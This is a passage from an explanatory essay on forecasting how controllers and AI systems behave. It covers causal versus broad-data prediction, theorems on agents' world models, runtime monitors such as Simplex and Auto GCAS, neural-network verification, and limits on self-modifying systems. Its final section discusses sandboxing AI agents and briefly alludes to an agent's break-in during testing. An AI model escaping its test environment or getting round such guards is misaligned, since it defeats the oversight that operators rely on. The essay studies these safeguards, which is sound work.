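One reason the causal features predicted less accurately is that they contained too little information. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Effects can be better evidence than causes, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms. Adding anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them.

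The domains may also have differed too little to favor causal predictors. Suppose one state has many young renters and another has many retired homeowners, but a young renter is equally likely to be poor in either state. The best prediction for each type of person is then the same in both states, and leaving out a feature only loses information. The mathematical case for causal predictors is that they have the smallest possible worst-case error when the features may change by any amount, provided the table includes every direct cause and the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same. This guarantee matters little if the changes are small. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs, and they ask its supporters for real datasets where causal methods predict better.

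### Replies from the causal side

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps. They found that the features labelled causal were often the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, such as place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the other features had a stable relation to the outcome, which helps explain why they improved prediction. A complete causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or an unrecorded factor was interfering.

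This defends the theory but doesn't help a forecaster much. If researchers who consulted the medical and social literature couldn't identify the stable causes, a forecaster will find it hard to follow the advice to use them.

They also simulated an outcome

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s was 1 in training. The all-feature model won if s stayed at 1, and the causal model won if s became −1. A simple version shows where the advantage changes hands. Let a and b be 1, and let x, the noise and a single r be independent with a variance of 1. The average squared errors are then 1 + (1 − s)² for the all-feature model and 1 + s² for the model that uses only x:

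| s in the new conditions | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The link between r and the outcome has to lose more than half its strength before leaving r out becomes the better choice. (The equation uses r to produce y just as it uses x, so "non-causal" here really means "unstable".)

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains the success of non-causal features by hidden confounders that differ between places. Suppose that within any state, each extra child raises a household's chance of getting food stamps by 5 percentage points, but states with larger families have stricter rules. In one state, families average one child and 30% receive food stamps. In another, they average three children and 20% do. A forecaster who compares only these averages will conclude that each child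 lowers the chance by 5 points. A feature that indicates which rules apply, such as the local average family size, can correct this mistake even if it doesn't affect any household's claim. The paper shows that such stand-ins for missing causes improve prediction, and that relationships that hold everywhere aren't enough when the hidden factor shifts. On this account, the all-feature models succeeded partly because they used information about unrecorded causes.

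*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows, for linear models, how large a change must be before causal knowledge improves prediction. The forecaster has plenty of old data, a few labelled cases from the new conditions, and a list of feature sets that might have kept a stable relation to the outcome. Finding the best set takes a number of new cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the candidates. If the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the forecaster needs about a hundred times as many cases, and with fewer than that, no method can reliably benefit from the list. Larger changes in the mechanisms produce larger gaps, so even incomplete causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

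There is still little direct evidence from real tables. *CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new features from old ones, using an estimated causal structure as a loose guide. On census data, models using these features kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival program that followed correlations did worse than the unprocessed columns in two of the three moves. These results don't contradict those from the 16 tasks, because the *CAFE* program doesn't restrict itself to known causes.

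The worst failures come from artificial data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates objects whose shape predicts their label about 85% of the time. Their colour matches the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% in the test. An ordinary model's accuracy falls to 14% in the test, far worse than tossing a coin, while a model that uses only shape stays near 85%.

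Something similar can happen outside a simulation. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent such patients straight to intensive care. But if doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they would have removed the treatment that made those patients seem safe.

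### The case for broad data

The strongest argument that good prediction can do without causal knowledge is that few inputs are truly novel if the training data are varied enough. Some evidence comes from models that learn to fill in columns in many kinds of tables. A table with ten columns provides 5,120 different tasks, since any column can be the target and the model can use or ignore each of the other nine. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) kept the data fixed and varied only the number of these tasks used in training. Models trained on five tasks did barely better than chance on unrelated tables, while those trained on tens of thousands did well. The variety of relationships in training mattered more than the amount of data.

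The *Predictable artificial intelligence* paper adds that a forecaster often needs only the probability of success. Many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of successes, so a forecaster who knows the pattern doesn't need to know which mechanism produced it. Predicting from the pattern may be the only practical option for a large neural network, because nobody can trace the mechanism from input to output. The ADeLe predictors show that this can work, since they ranked successes above failures fairly well even on benchmarks outside their training data.

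Broad data help most when they break up misleading correlations, as in the mazes that trained DeepMind's agent B, where the pill and the floor varied independently. Such data can partly substitute for an experiment, but the forecaster still has to know that the two varied independently and have a record that is broad in the same way. Outsiders usually don't know what was in a commercial AI system's training data, so they can't tell which inputs are new to it.

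### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the best theoretical reply to the case for broad data. It proves that any agent that makes nearly the best decision under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its score, even if nobody designed it to reason about causes. Conversely, an agent with an accurate enough causal model can work out nearly the best decision after any such change.

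The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to choose an arm of a T-shaped maze in the dark and scores 1 if it finds the pill. Normally the pill is on the left in 80% of mazes, and the floor is sand when the pill is on the left and grass when it is on the right. Researchers now run a lottery. With probability α, they put the pill on the right. Otherwise, they lay a sand floor and leave the pill where it was. The agent knows α but not the result of the lottery. If q is the probability of the pill being on the left after someone lays sand, going left succeeds with probability (1 − α)q. The best choice therefore switches from left to right when

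(1 − α)q = 1/2, or q = 1 / (2(1 − α))

If the agent switches at α = 0.375, q is 0.8. The researchers then repeat the lottery with a grass floor. If the agent switches at the same point, it is correctly acting as if the floor had no effect on the pill.

An agent that mistook the correlation for a cause would act as if laying grass moved the pill to the right. It would always go right after someone laid grass, and with α at zero it would find the pill 20% of the time instead of 80%. An agent that scores well in every lottery can't be making this mistake. If it may fall short of the best score by up to 0.05, its switching point could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.41, and the researchers can infer only that q is between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that when the shortfall is small, this uncertainty shrinks in proportion to it, although weak causal links may remain undetectable.

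The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must know which change has occurred and do well under every mixture of changes of this kind, including ones that hide some of its observations. The researchers must know how the agent's score depends on the outcome. The agent's decision must not alter the surroundings that determine its score, which excludes nearly every controller in a closed loop. The theorem also has exceptions, for example when a factor makes results more variable without changing their average.

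Forecasting usually meets that last condition, since a forecast that nobody acts on doesn't affect the result. Richens and Everitt include prediction among the tasks their theorem covers, so the theorem applies to forecasters as well as controllers. Someone who could predict a controller's success almost perfectly under every such change would have to know, at least implicitly, how the controller and its surroundings work. The theorem doesn't require this knowledge of a forecaster who needs to be right only in the cities where a car already drives. It therefore doesn't refute the 16-task study, which didn't require its models to handle every possible change.

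Richens and Everitt, with David Abel, extended the idea in *General agents contain world models* (2025) to agents whose actions have consequences over many steps. As Levine describes it, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, and an algorithm can extract the probability of each result of each action from the agent's choices. If each goal is a chain of n smaller goals, the error in these probabilities shrinks like 1/√n, so making the chains four times as long halves the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and act partly at random.

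These theorems help an outside forecaster less than they may seem to. To extract the model, the forecaster has to see what the agent does across a huge family of changes or goals. A record of ordinary use might give no indication of which treatment the medical system would choose. Levine also points out that the 2024 theorem doesn't establish how, or whether, the model exists as a distinct part inside the agent.

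The theorems suggest a shortcut. A forecaster who knows that an agent adapts well, and knows its goal, can study the environment instead of the agent and expect the agent to do roughly what works best there. This is the intentional stance, with a condition on when to use it. Agent A in the maze failed that condition, though it seemed competent until someone moved the pill.

### Tests of causal models in AI agents

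If causal models are so useful, giving one to an agent should help it. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, tested this with language-model agents on simulated household chores and customer service. Some agents had a world model, meaning a component that predicts what will happen next. One kind learned from sequences of past events. Another received the true graph of which parts of the system affect which. The researchers' own method, CausalCompose, estimates the graph from what follows the agent's actions, then uses it to check each proposed action and revise it if necessary. The agents completed these shares of the tasks:

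| Agent | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Model of past sequences | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| True causal graph | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| CausalCompose | 50% | 55% | 39% |

On the household tasks, the true graph helped with only one extra task out of 134. On the airline tasks, agents with the true graph did worse than agents that had learned from sequences. In another test, success with the same true graph rose from 45% to 75% when the researchers highlighted the current goal. Correct causal information is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't use it. CausalCompose did best throughout, but it also checks for missing prerequisites and blocks unsuitable actions, so its advantage can't be credited to causal knowledge alone. These results have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai describe such results as diagnostic comparisons rather than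 precise rankings.

Reddy and colleagues' simulation gave a clearer result. As they increased the strength of a hidden confounder from 0 to 1, the sequence model's average squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed near 0.040. The causal model's advantage shrank by about half when the observed action revealed more about the confounder, which fits their explanation for the tables.

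Good performance doesn't prove that an agent has learned how its world works, either. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a small language model to predict the results of its actions in the same set of household chores. For comparison, they trained copies on results taken from unrelated moments, or with rewards decided by a virtual coin toss:

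| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True results | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched results | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model trained on mismatched results was much worse at predicting its world than the untrained one, but it completed three times as many tasks on the first attempt. All the trained versions compared more possible actions and spent less time repeating themselves, which may explain most of the gain. This is consistent with the theorems, since none of these agents was close to optimal. But an outsider can't infer from a higher success rate that an agent has an accurate world model.

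The same caution applies to an earlier claim about drones. In 2021, Charles Vorbach, Ramin Hasani and colleagues at MIT reported in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* that networks built from differential equations could learn the causal structure of navigation tasks from camera images. In a simulator, these networks flew better than several other kinds of network, and maps of what influenced their decisions highlighted the target rather than the scenery. This is encouraging evidence that some designs are less prone to shortcuts, but an outsider still can't use it to predict what the drone will do when something else changes.

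### When the causal model is wrong

Causal forecasters can fail too, and they may be more confident when they do. One danger is mistaking a feature for a cause. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a method that chooses which features to use in each environment. The paper warns that if a user forces the method to keep a supposed cause, it can't drop that feature even in environments where the feature makes predictions worse.

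A real cause may also have a different effect elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, but much less in California. A model can also omit the causal link that matters, even if every link it contains is correct. An engineer with an accurate model of a thermostat and its house would not have predicted the cold study unless the model included the ovens behind the wall.

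Small errors in a causal model can also accumulate. Song and Cai prove that a causal model will very probably beat a purely observational one if the bias it removes exceeds the errors in its own parts, after those errors have spread through the system. If the errors are larger, the proof doesn't guarantee this. If 90% of an error returns on each pass through a loop, the total grows to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times the original error. If all of it returns, the total grows without limit.

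### Which side has the evidence

Neither side has much experimental evidence about extreme values, but knowing the mechanism gives a forecaster a clear advantage. The heater with the 10 kW limit can keep a room at most 50 degrees warmer than the air outside. A forecaster who knows this will predict that a room set to 65°F starts to cool once the outdoor temperature falls below 15°F. The formula fitted to the winter log predicts an output of 12 kW at 5°F, which is more than the heater can produce. A causal forecaster who knew the controller's rule but not the heater's limit would make the same mistake.

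A broad record is often enough to predict well for new combinations of familiar values, even without causal knowledge. The ADeLe results support this, and the 16 tables suggest that leaving out non-causal features usually makes predictions worse. The record is not enough when two features always appeared together in it, as the failures of the robots trained with matching backgrounds illustrate.

The evidence that prediction needs causal knowledge is strongest when mechanisms change, and it comes from theorems, simulations and cases such as the pneumonia model. The size of the change also matters, since some relationships changed between domains in the 16 tables and the models that used all features still predicted better. A causal forecaster also has to know which mechanism has changed, such as the heater's stuck sensor, or have enough new cases to find out.

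## How can a controller be built so that outsiders can predict it?

Unlike a forecaster, a designer can choose a controller that is easier to predict. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that explains why designers should make this choice at the start, instead of building a controller and working out its behaviour afterwards.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, applies this result to safety. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for unsafe behaviour and wanted to know whether some harmless program ever finishes. They could write a second program that runs the first and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe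 only if the first one finishes, so the checker would show whether it does. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. It works like the machine that reads a forecaster's slip of paper and prints the other digit.

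The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but designers can choose a program that is easy to predict. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe. It will reject some safe programs, but every program it approves will be safe.

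Designers can also make questions about a program's behavior easier to answer. *Rice's Theorem*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that anyone can always find out whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps. *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design* (Pike, 2016) advises engineers to write critical systems in languages that can't express every possible computation. For example, if a language allows only loops with a fixed number of repeats, every program in it finishes.

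An ordinary neural network always finishes too, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If the input is 20 bits long, a tester can try all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Trying every 100-bit input at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, so the tester needs a better method, even though the question still has an answer. An agent that calls the network repeatedly might never finish, so Melo and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on the number of steps.

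Some researchers argue that a very capable AI system could run any program as part of its work, so the theorem would apply to it after all. CSER answers that designers don't have to allow this. That answer is weaker now that coding agents such as Codex routinely write and run new programs. An outsider can still rely on limits on those programs, such as a time limit or a blocked network connection, without knowing what each program will do. Fox (2024) goes further in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether people can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

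Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict all the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter.

This is plausible for point predictions by an unaided person, since someone who always loses to a chess program can't predict its every move. But the same person can predict that the program will make only legal moves if the board software rejects all others, and this takes no skill at chess. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that no shortcut can predict in full detail but that are predictable at a coarser scale. He still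 concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible. That would follow only if safety required people to name each action in advance, but it can be enough to predict the set of actions the controller will stay within.

### Limiting the inputs

People can make a controller more predictable by restricting the conditions in which they use it. Engineers call the declared operating conditions of a driverless car, such as freeways in daylight, its operational design domain. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) recommends a separate monitor, built from conventional software, to check that the car is still inside its domain. A car restricted in this way refuses some journeys it could have completed. The declared conditions may also have gaps, since they might include unlit traffic signals without mentioning thousands of them at once.

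No list covers everything a camera might record, so designers also use detectors of unfamiliar input. One common kind compresses each image to a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The detector is trained only on the controller's training images, so it usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image is therefore a warning that the input may be unfamiliar to the controller.

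Other detectors use the confidence of the network that classifies the images. In 2018, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested this with a classifier trained on small photographs. When both detectors were set to accept 95% of familiar images, a simple detector also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar images from another collection, while their improved version accepted 4.3%. Detectors do worse when the unfamiliar images look like the familiar ones. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 comparison on a large photo collection, one of the better methods had an AUROC of about 0.96 for obviously different pictures but about 0.78 for similar ones.

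Even the improved detector would raise many false alarms in a car. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images, the detector would catch about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, but it would also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be real. A car that stopped at every warning would hardly move. The designer can make the car wait for several warnings in a row before it stops, but this delays its response to a real one.

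Jha and colleagues consider such detectors prudent but doubt that they add much assurance, because changes to a few pixels can often defeat them. Detectors can also miss a changed mechanism if it produces familiar readings. The heater's sensor, for example, stuck at 64°F, a reading the controller had received many times before.

### Guarding the outputs

In May 2016, a student pilot fainted in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A program called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce a design that also works when the pilot is a computer.

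The design is often called Simplex, and Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two controllers so that the whole has the safety of one and the features of the other. A complex controller runs the system until a monitor detects that the system is about to reach a state from which a simple backup controller could no longer return it to safety. The monitor then switches to the backup.

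The monitor has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent it from doing so. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state where the car hasn't hit the wall, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which it can still avoid the wall for good. The monitor has to keep the car in the safe set. Auto GCAS does the same for an aircraft by calculating the path of its standard recovery manoeuvre and comparing it with a map of the terrain. It takes over if the path, with a safety margin, would meet the ground.

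An outsider can then predict that the aircraft won't hit the ground, even without being able to predict the pilot. The safety argument doesn't involve the complex controller, so engineers don't have to repeat it whenever that controller changes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers this design as an alternative to verifying the complex function. The standard is meant mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and one aim is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

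Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying into terrain causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. These figures come from organisations that developed the system. Counting a save also assumes that the pilot would otherwise have died, though this is easy to believe when the pilot was unconscious. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system.

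False alarms are the main drawback. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked pilots to dive towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground.

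Interventions can also cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that automatic emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. They suggest a middle layer that acts earlier and more gently. Suppose the driving software takes an object for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A second system that treats the object as possibly dangerous could change lanes and avoid the need for emergency braking. Jha and colleagues describe a conflict in which the main software gives a cyclist extra room and a lane-keeping monitor steers the car back towards the cyclist.

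The backup has to be safe too. A car's backup can usually stop the car, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might circle at a safe height. Stopping can also cause harm, as the Waymo cars in San Francisco showed. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a version of Simplex that checks the backup's plan during operation, so the backup doesn't have to be proven safe in advance.

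A monitor that prevents every collision may still let the controller fail at its task. For example, a delivery car could avoid every obstacle and still run out of charge far from home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds a check on whether a command leaves enough of the budget to reach the remaining checkpoints.

Melo and colleagues propose the same kind of guard for AI systems in general. A "judge" function checks each output and replaces a forbidden one with a harmless default. But someone has to write the judge, and a rule against misleading the user is harder to state than a rule against changing files outside one folder.

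### Proving what a neural network will do

Instead of guarding a network, engineers can sometimes prove limits on its outputs for a whole range of inputs. The simplest method is to calculate each unit's output range from the ranges of its inputs. If a unit computes 2x − y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, as many do, the range becomes 0 to 2. Repeating this for every unit, layer by layer, gives limits on the final output.

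These limits are reliable but often too wide. Suppose two units both output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two outputs as independent, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by considering separately the cases where each unit is on or off. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a practical tool has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

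In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used mathematical proof to check neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid others. To save memory, engineers had trained 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, to imitate the original design's lookup table, which took up more than two gigabytes. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that networks they checked would never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network broke a different rule.

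Each of these proofs covers one piece of advice, but a collision results from a series of turns, so the proofs are not enough to predict what the aircraft will do. To cover the closed loop, engineers start with a set of possible positions, work out every piece of advice the network could give there, and use a model of the aircraft to calculate every position that could follow, then repeat the process step by step. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed an early network version of ACAS Xu this way. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight, they found cases that ended in collisions.

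Verification tools now handle much larger networks, but often for narrower claims. In 2022, an annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with about 138 million learned numbers, but the claims there concerned small changes to particular pictures. Proving that a car's camera software will never miss a pedestrian would require a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that formal methods work for networks with few inputs but not for the large perception networks in driverless cars.

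### Rules and models that people can read

Designers can also choose a controller whose rules people can follow. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained a neural network to play simple games, then used its decisions to build a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions. They proved that their tree for a toy version of *Pong* would never lose.

A decision tree is readable only if it is small and its questions make sense. Ten yes-or-no questions in a row can lead to 1,024 endings. A driving rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" is clear, but the car still needs a learned network to decide whether a pedestrian is there. An outsider who knows the rule may still be unable to predict the car, because they may not know what its software has detected. A small tree may also perform worse than the network it replaces.

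Bloomfield and Rushby would rather have the car keep an explicit model of its surroundings, such as a map annotated with each object's position and speed, and use it to predict the next sensor readings. If a reading is close to the prediction, events are going as expected. A large gap means either the sensor or the model is wrong, so the software should investigate before acting on the new reading.

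The same idea would have helped with the stuck heater sensor. Four hours after the sensor stuck, the heater was supplying 5 kW and the outdoor temperature was still 50°F. A model of the room would have predicted a reading of 75°F, but the sensor still showed 64°F. An alarm set for a 5-degree gap would have gone off within two and a half hours of the sensor sticking. The alarm compares the reading with what the heater's output should have caused, so it catches a fault that a detector of unfamiliar readings would miss.

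Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that language models have no world model and are therefore "completely unpredictable". That conclusion is too strong, since the ADeLe predictors did much better than chance at forecasting where language models would succeed. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this conclusion, is to have a separate tool try to prove that a program written by a language model is correct. If the proof fails, the tool can return an example of the error and the model can try again.

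### Limiting change

All this knowledge can go out of date if the controller keeps learning. The simplest remedy is to freeze the learned numbers before release, so that people use the same controller they tested. Its rule is then fixed, but a controller with memory can still respond differently to the same input. A frozen controller also can't adapt when its surroundings change. Smith points out that a system can fall below the accepted level of safety without changing, if its owner moves it to a new environment or connects it to other systems whose timing breaks an assumption.

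A compromise is to declare in advance which changes are allowed. Since December 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices include a "predetermined change control plan" in their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. A plan for an infusion pump might allow the maker to retrain the controller on data from more hospitals if the pump still passes a fixed set of tests, but not to extend the pump's use to newborns.

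Under such a plan, a hospital knows which properties the maker has promised to preserve in next year's pump, though not exactly how the pump will behave. The reliability of that promise depends on the maker's tests. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a dangerous version, and the maker tests 20 dangerous versions over the years, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such limits are unavoidable. He applies Rice's theorem to a system that can rewrite itself and concludes that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, so automatic guarantees can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system, as Melo and colleagues propose, but says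 this doesn't cover whatever the system turns into. He also argues that having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of the job would be just as hard to verify.

His theorem is again about arbitrary changes, but a designer can restrict the system to rewrites that come with a proof, or put the guard outside the part of the system that changes. The supervisor also doesn't need to match the system's intelligence if it only has to block certain actions. Auto GCAS can detect that an aircraft is about to hit the ground even though it can't fly a combat mission. Gumbau Mezquita says that guards and proofs each sacrifice some generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, and for many controllers the loss is acceptable.

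### A braking limit worked by hand

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. Complex planning software chooses its speed and path, and a simple guard can override the planner and brake. The guard takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second (6 m/s²). If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the stopping distance is

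d = vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The guard brakes as soon as a stationary object in the car's path is 26.25 metres away. An outsider can therefore predict that the car will stop before it reaches any such object that comes into view at least that far away. This holds whatever the planner does, even if its input is unlike anything in its training data. The prediction doesn't cover someone who steps out 20 metres ahead, because the car can't stop within that distance.

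The calculation assumes that the planner can't speed the car up during the half-second delay. If the car could accelerate at 3 m/s², it would reach 16.5 m/s before braking and need about 30.6 metres to stop. The designer has to either use the longer distance or prevent the planner from accelerating the car near an obstacle.

The prediction also depends on the road, the brakes and the sensor. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres. The next table shows what happens if the guard still brakes when its sensor shows an object 26.25 metres away:

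| Error in the guard's model | Distance needed | Distance available | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25 m | 26.25 m | no impact |
| Brakes manage 3 m/s² instead of 6 | 45 m | 26.25 m | 10.6 m/s |
| Delay is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 33.75 m | 26.25 m | 9.5 m/s |
| Object is 5 metres closer than the sensor shows | 26.25 m | 21.25 m | 7.7 m/s |

The guard follows its rule in every row. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model behind it. They recommend models that allow for a range of conditions. A guard that always assumed a braking rate of 3 m/s² would be safe on the wet road, but it would brake much earlier than necessary on a dry one. With that guard, a car that could see only 26.25 metres ahead would have to slow to about 11 metres per second even in good weather.

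Sensing may be the hardest part to get right. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Jha and colleagues recount that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software never correctly predicted her path. At about 43 mph, the car was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her, and by the formula above it could have stopped in about 40 metres. A guard with the right braking formula could still have failed if it had relied on the same model of the surroundings, which didn't show her moving into the car's path.

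The guard therefore reduces what an outsider has to know about the controller, but makes knowledge of the plant more important. The outsider needs to know how quickly the car slows when someone applies the brakes on a given surface, rather than which features of the scene the planner responds to. This is a question about an intervention. Engineers can't answer it well from a log of ordinary driving, because drivers rarely brake as hard as they can and tend to brake earlier in the rain, so they apply the brakes fully on a test track in dry, wet and icy conditions.

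This is usually a good exchange for a car, because a few measurements can describe its brakes and a software update to the planner doesn't change the brakes. It is less favourable when the plant includes people, as it did with the 737 MAX, because a simple formula can't describe how a pilot will react. For an AI agent, the plant is a computer and everything it can reach. Outsiders can predict that an agent will stay inside one folder or test environment without knowing its goals, but only if every route out is closed. A better forecast of the break-in at Hugging Face would have had to come from studying the test environment.
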